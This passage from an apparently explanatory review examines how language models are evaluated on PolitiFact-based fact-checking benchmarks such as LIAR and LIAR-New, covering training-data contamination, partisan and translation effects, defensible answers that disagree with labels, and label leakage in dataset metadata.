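The share of claims that met this criterion ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5.2 to 29 percent for Qwen3.5. All six models scored higher on these claims than on the rest, even though they had web search for both. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest difference in macro F1, with 61.2 percent on the potentially contaminated claims and 49.9 percent on the others.

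"Contaminated" is a misleading word for many of these claims. One was that Donald Trump's son Barron had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age for senators, which is 30. This is a legitimate use of knowledge and doesn't depend on a verdict. Excluding such claims makes sense in a test of searching, but a test of judging truth should include them. The excluded claims may also just be easier than the others.

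He and colleagues then kept only the 154 claims that no model could answer from memory by any of the three measures. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1 on three labels, at 55.9 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 63.6 percent, but 68 percent of these claims are false, so always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate. Macro F1 is the fairer measure, though it depends heavily on only 19 true claims.

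*VeriTaS* and the study by He and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in the same fact-checking system, DEFAME. The model correctly classified 87 percent of the claims in *VeriTaS* but only 67 to 75 percent of those collected by He and colleagues. Since the model was the same, the difference more likely comes from the rewritten claims in *VeriTaS* and the "not enough evidence" label in the other dataset, which applies to 19 percent of the 154 hardest claims.

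*CANDY* (2025) reports a similar loss for older models in Chinese, with accuracy 6.9 percent lower on average for claims that the models could not have seen in training. No published test seems to combine recent PolitiFact claims, current models and a search that excludes fact-checks.

### Does the speaker or the language change the verdict?

A prompted model could still have shortcuts from its general training. Changing something that has no bearing on whether a claim is true can reveal them. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) presented 552 politically neutral claims as posts by a "Proud Democrat", a "Proud Republican" or someone with no party label. It compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

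Post-training shifted the verdicts of Llama-3.1 and Tülu-3 against Republican posts relative to Democratic ones, and the shift was about three times as large in Tülu-3 as in Llama-3.1. OLMo-2 shifted slightly the other way, so the partisan bias is not consistent across language models. Still, the party label should not have affected the verdicts. The effect might be larger or smaller on political claims, and a test would have to separate the party label from what the model has learned about each party's usual claims.

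Many tests on PolitiFact data give the model the speaker's name. In the study of curated context, every prompt included the claim's source, which might be "Viral image" or "Facebook posts". Such a source alone could push a model towards the right answer, as could the words "image shows" in a claim. The study did not test what happens if the source is missing or wrong.

Translating a claim changes its wording but should not change whether it is true. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* tested GPT-4 on a French version of LIAR-New, translated by two native speakers, and macro F1 fell from 68.8 to 61.8 percent. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may have taken "the president" to mean the French one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also fell from 73.7 to 66.1 percent on the Possible claims, which need little guessing about context. GPT-4 may also have been worse at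 French than at English.

### When a wrong answer is reasonable

Even a good test compares the model's answer with a single label, and a reasonable answer can differ from that label. Two researchers working with Thibault read 100 of GPT-4's answers on LIAR-New, produced with search, that didn't match PolitiFact's ratings. They compared GPT-4's reasoning with PolitiFact's articles and judged the reasoning valid in 55 cases, invalid in 30 and open to interpretation in 15.

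In one of the 55 cases, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the text did not mention the video and the statement was true on its own. The inflation claim is a different kind of case, because GPT-4's answer was correct for a later date. A similar review of FEVER found that GPT-4's predecessor had rejected the claim "Vietnam is a place" on the grounds that Vietnam is not just a place but a country.

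The figure of 55 is rough. The two researchers initially agreed on only 60 of the 100 answers and settled the rest by discussion. They also co-wrote the study, and they could see GPT-4's explanation, which may have made its answers seem more reasonable. Still, both called the reasoning valid in 38 cases before any discussion, so the problem is not small.

Ambiguous claims matter most for accurate models. Suppose a model matches the label for 80 of 100 claims and its mismatches divide as they did here. Of its 20 mismatched verdicts, 11 would be valid, 3 debatable and 6 clearly wrong. An improvement from 80 to 85 percent could then mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or only that it agrees more often with PolitiFact's reading of ambiguous claims.

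A model can also reach a matching label through bad reasoning, although the reviewers found few such cases. Of 100 answers that matched PolitiFact's rating, they agreed that 76 had valid reasoning and that one was wrong. On scientific claims, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that only 19 percent of GPT-5's lines of reasoning followed those of human fact-checkers. Evidence also supported most of the others, so the model had often reached its verdict through different reasoning.

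#### Encoders and generative models

RoBERTa outputs a label without an explanation, so nobody can tell whether a wrong answer reflects a different reading of the claim. It also trains on thousands of PolitiFact ratings and so learns how PolitiFact tends to rate ambiguous claims, while a prompted GPT-4 has no such examples. Thibault and colleagues therefore argue that label-based scores understate the advantage of generative models, and that researchers should not use these scores alone to compare them with classifiers like RoBERTa.

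The argument is convincing up to a point, but adding the valid answers to GPT-4's score alone would be unfair to RoBERTa. If a claim has two defensible labels, RoBERTa should also get credit for either one. It would be fairer for annotators to decide which labels are defensible for each claim before seeing any model's answer, and then to score all models against those labels.

Thibault and colleagues tried to automate the review instead. They gave GPT-4 the model's explanation and the fact-checking article, and asked it to rate how strongly the two contradicted each other from 0 to 10. With the best threshold, its judgments matched those of the human reviewers 68 percent of the time. This is only slightly better than always answering "valid", which would match the reviewers 65 percent of the time, since 55 of the 85 answers were valid after excluding the 15 uncertain cases.

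### Evaluation Quality Assurance

To catch such problems earlier, Thibault and colleagues propose a routine they call Evaluation Quality Assurance. Researchers who introduce a new detection method would check whether their data and metrics can support their conclusions, and report the weaknesses they could not rule out. For instance, they would warn that a method tested only on American politics may not work for other countries. At a minimum, they would read 25 correct and 25 incorrect answers, chosen at random. Thibault and colleagues also recommend their own tests for predictive keywords and dates, and for infeasible claims.

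Reading 50 examples takes an hour or two, and it would reveal some of LIAR's problems but not others:

| Problem | Would reading 50 examples reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Entries that contain no claim, such as "On redistricting" | Probably |
| Reasonable answers that count as errors | Yes, if the model explains itself; about 14 of the 25 errors at the rate found on LIAR-New |
| PolitiFact's own article among the sources | Yes, if the answers contain links; about 23 of 50 at GPT-4o's rate |
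| A credit history that contains the label | Only if the reader also looks at the counts |
| Verdicts memorised in pretraining | Rarely |
| Names and phrases that often occur with one label | No |

LIAR's credit history can leak the label, which is easy to miss. Buchholz prints a sample entry, a claim by the Texas politician Roberto Alonzo with the label "false". Four of the five counts in his credit history are zero and one is 1. Buchholz's list assigns the 1 to half-true, but it is in second place, where Wang's paper puts the count for "false". The columns were probably mislabelled, in which case the 1 is the rating that a model is supposed to predict. The leak did not affect Buchholz's own models because they were given only the statement.

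Weak associations between words and labels are even harder to see. A phrase that occurs in 2 percent of claims will appear about once in 50 examples, and nobody can tell from one example that the phrase usually accompanies a low rating. The recommended tests do not detect these associations in LIAR, which has no dates and passes the keyword test despite the word-counting SVM's results. Someone could therefore follow every recommendation and still report that LIAR has no predictive keywords.
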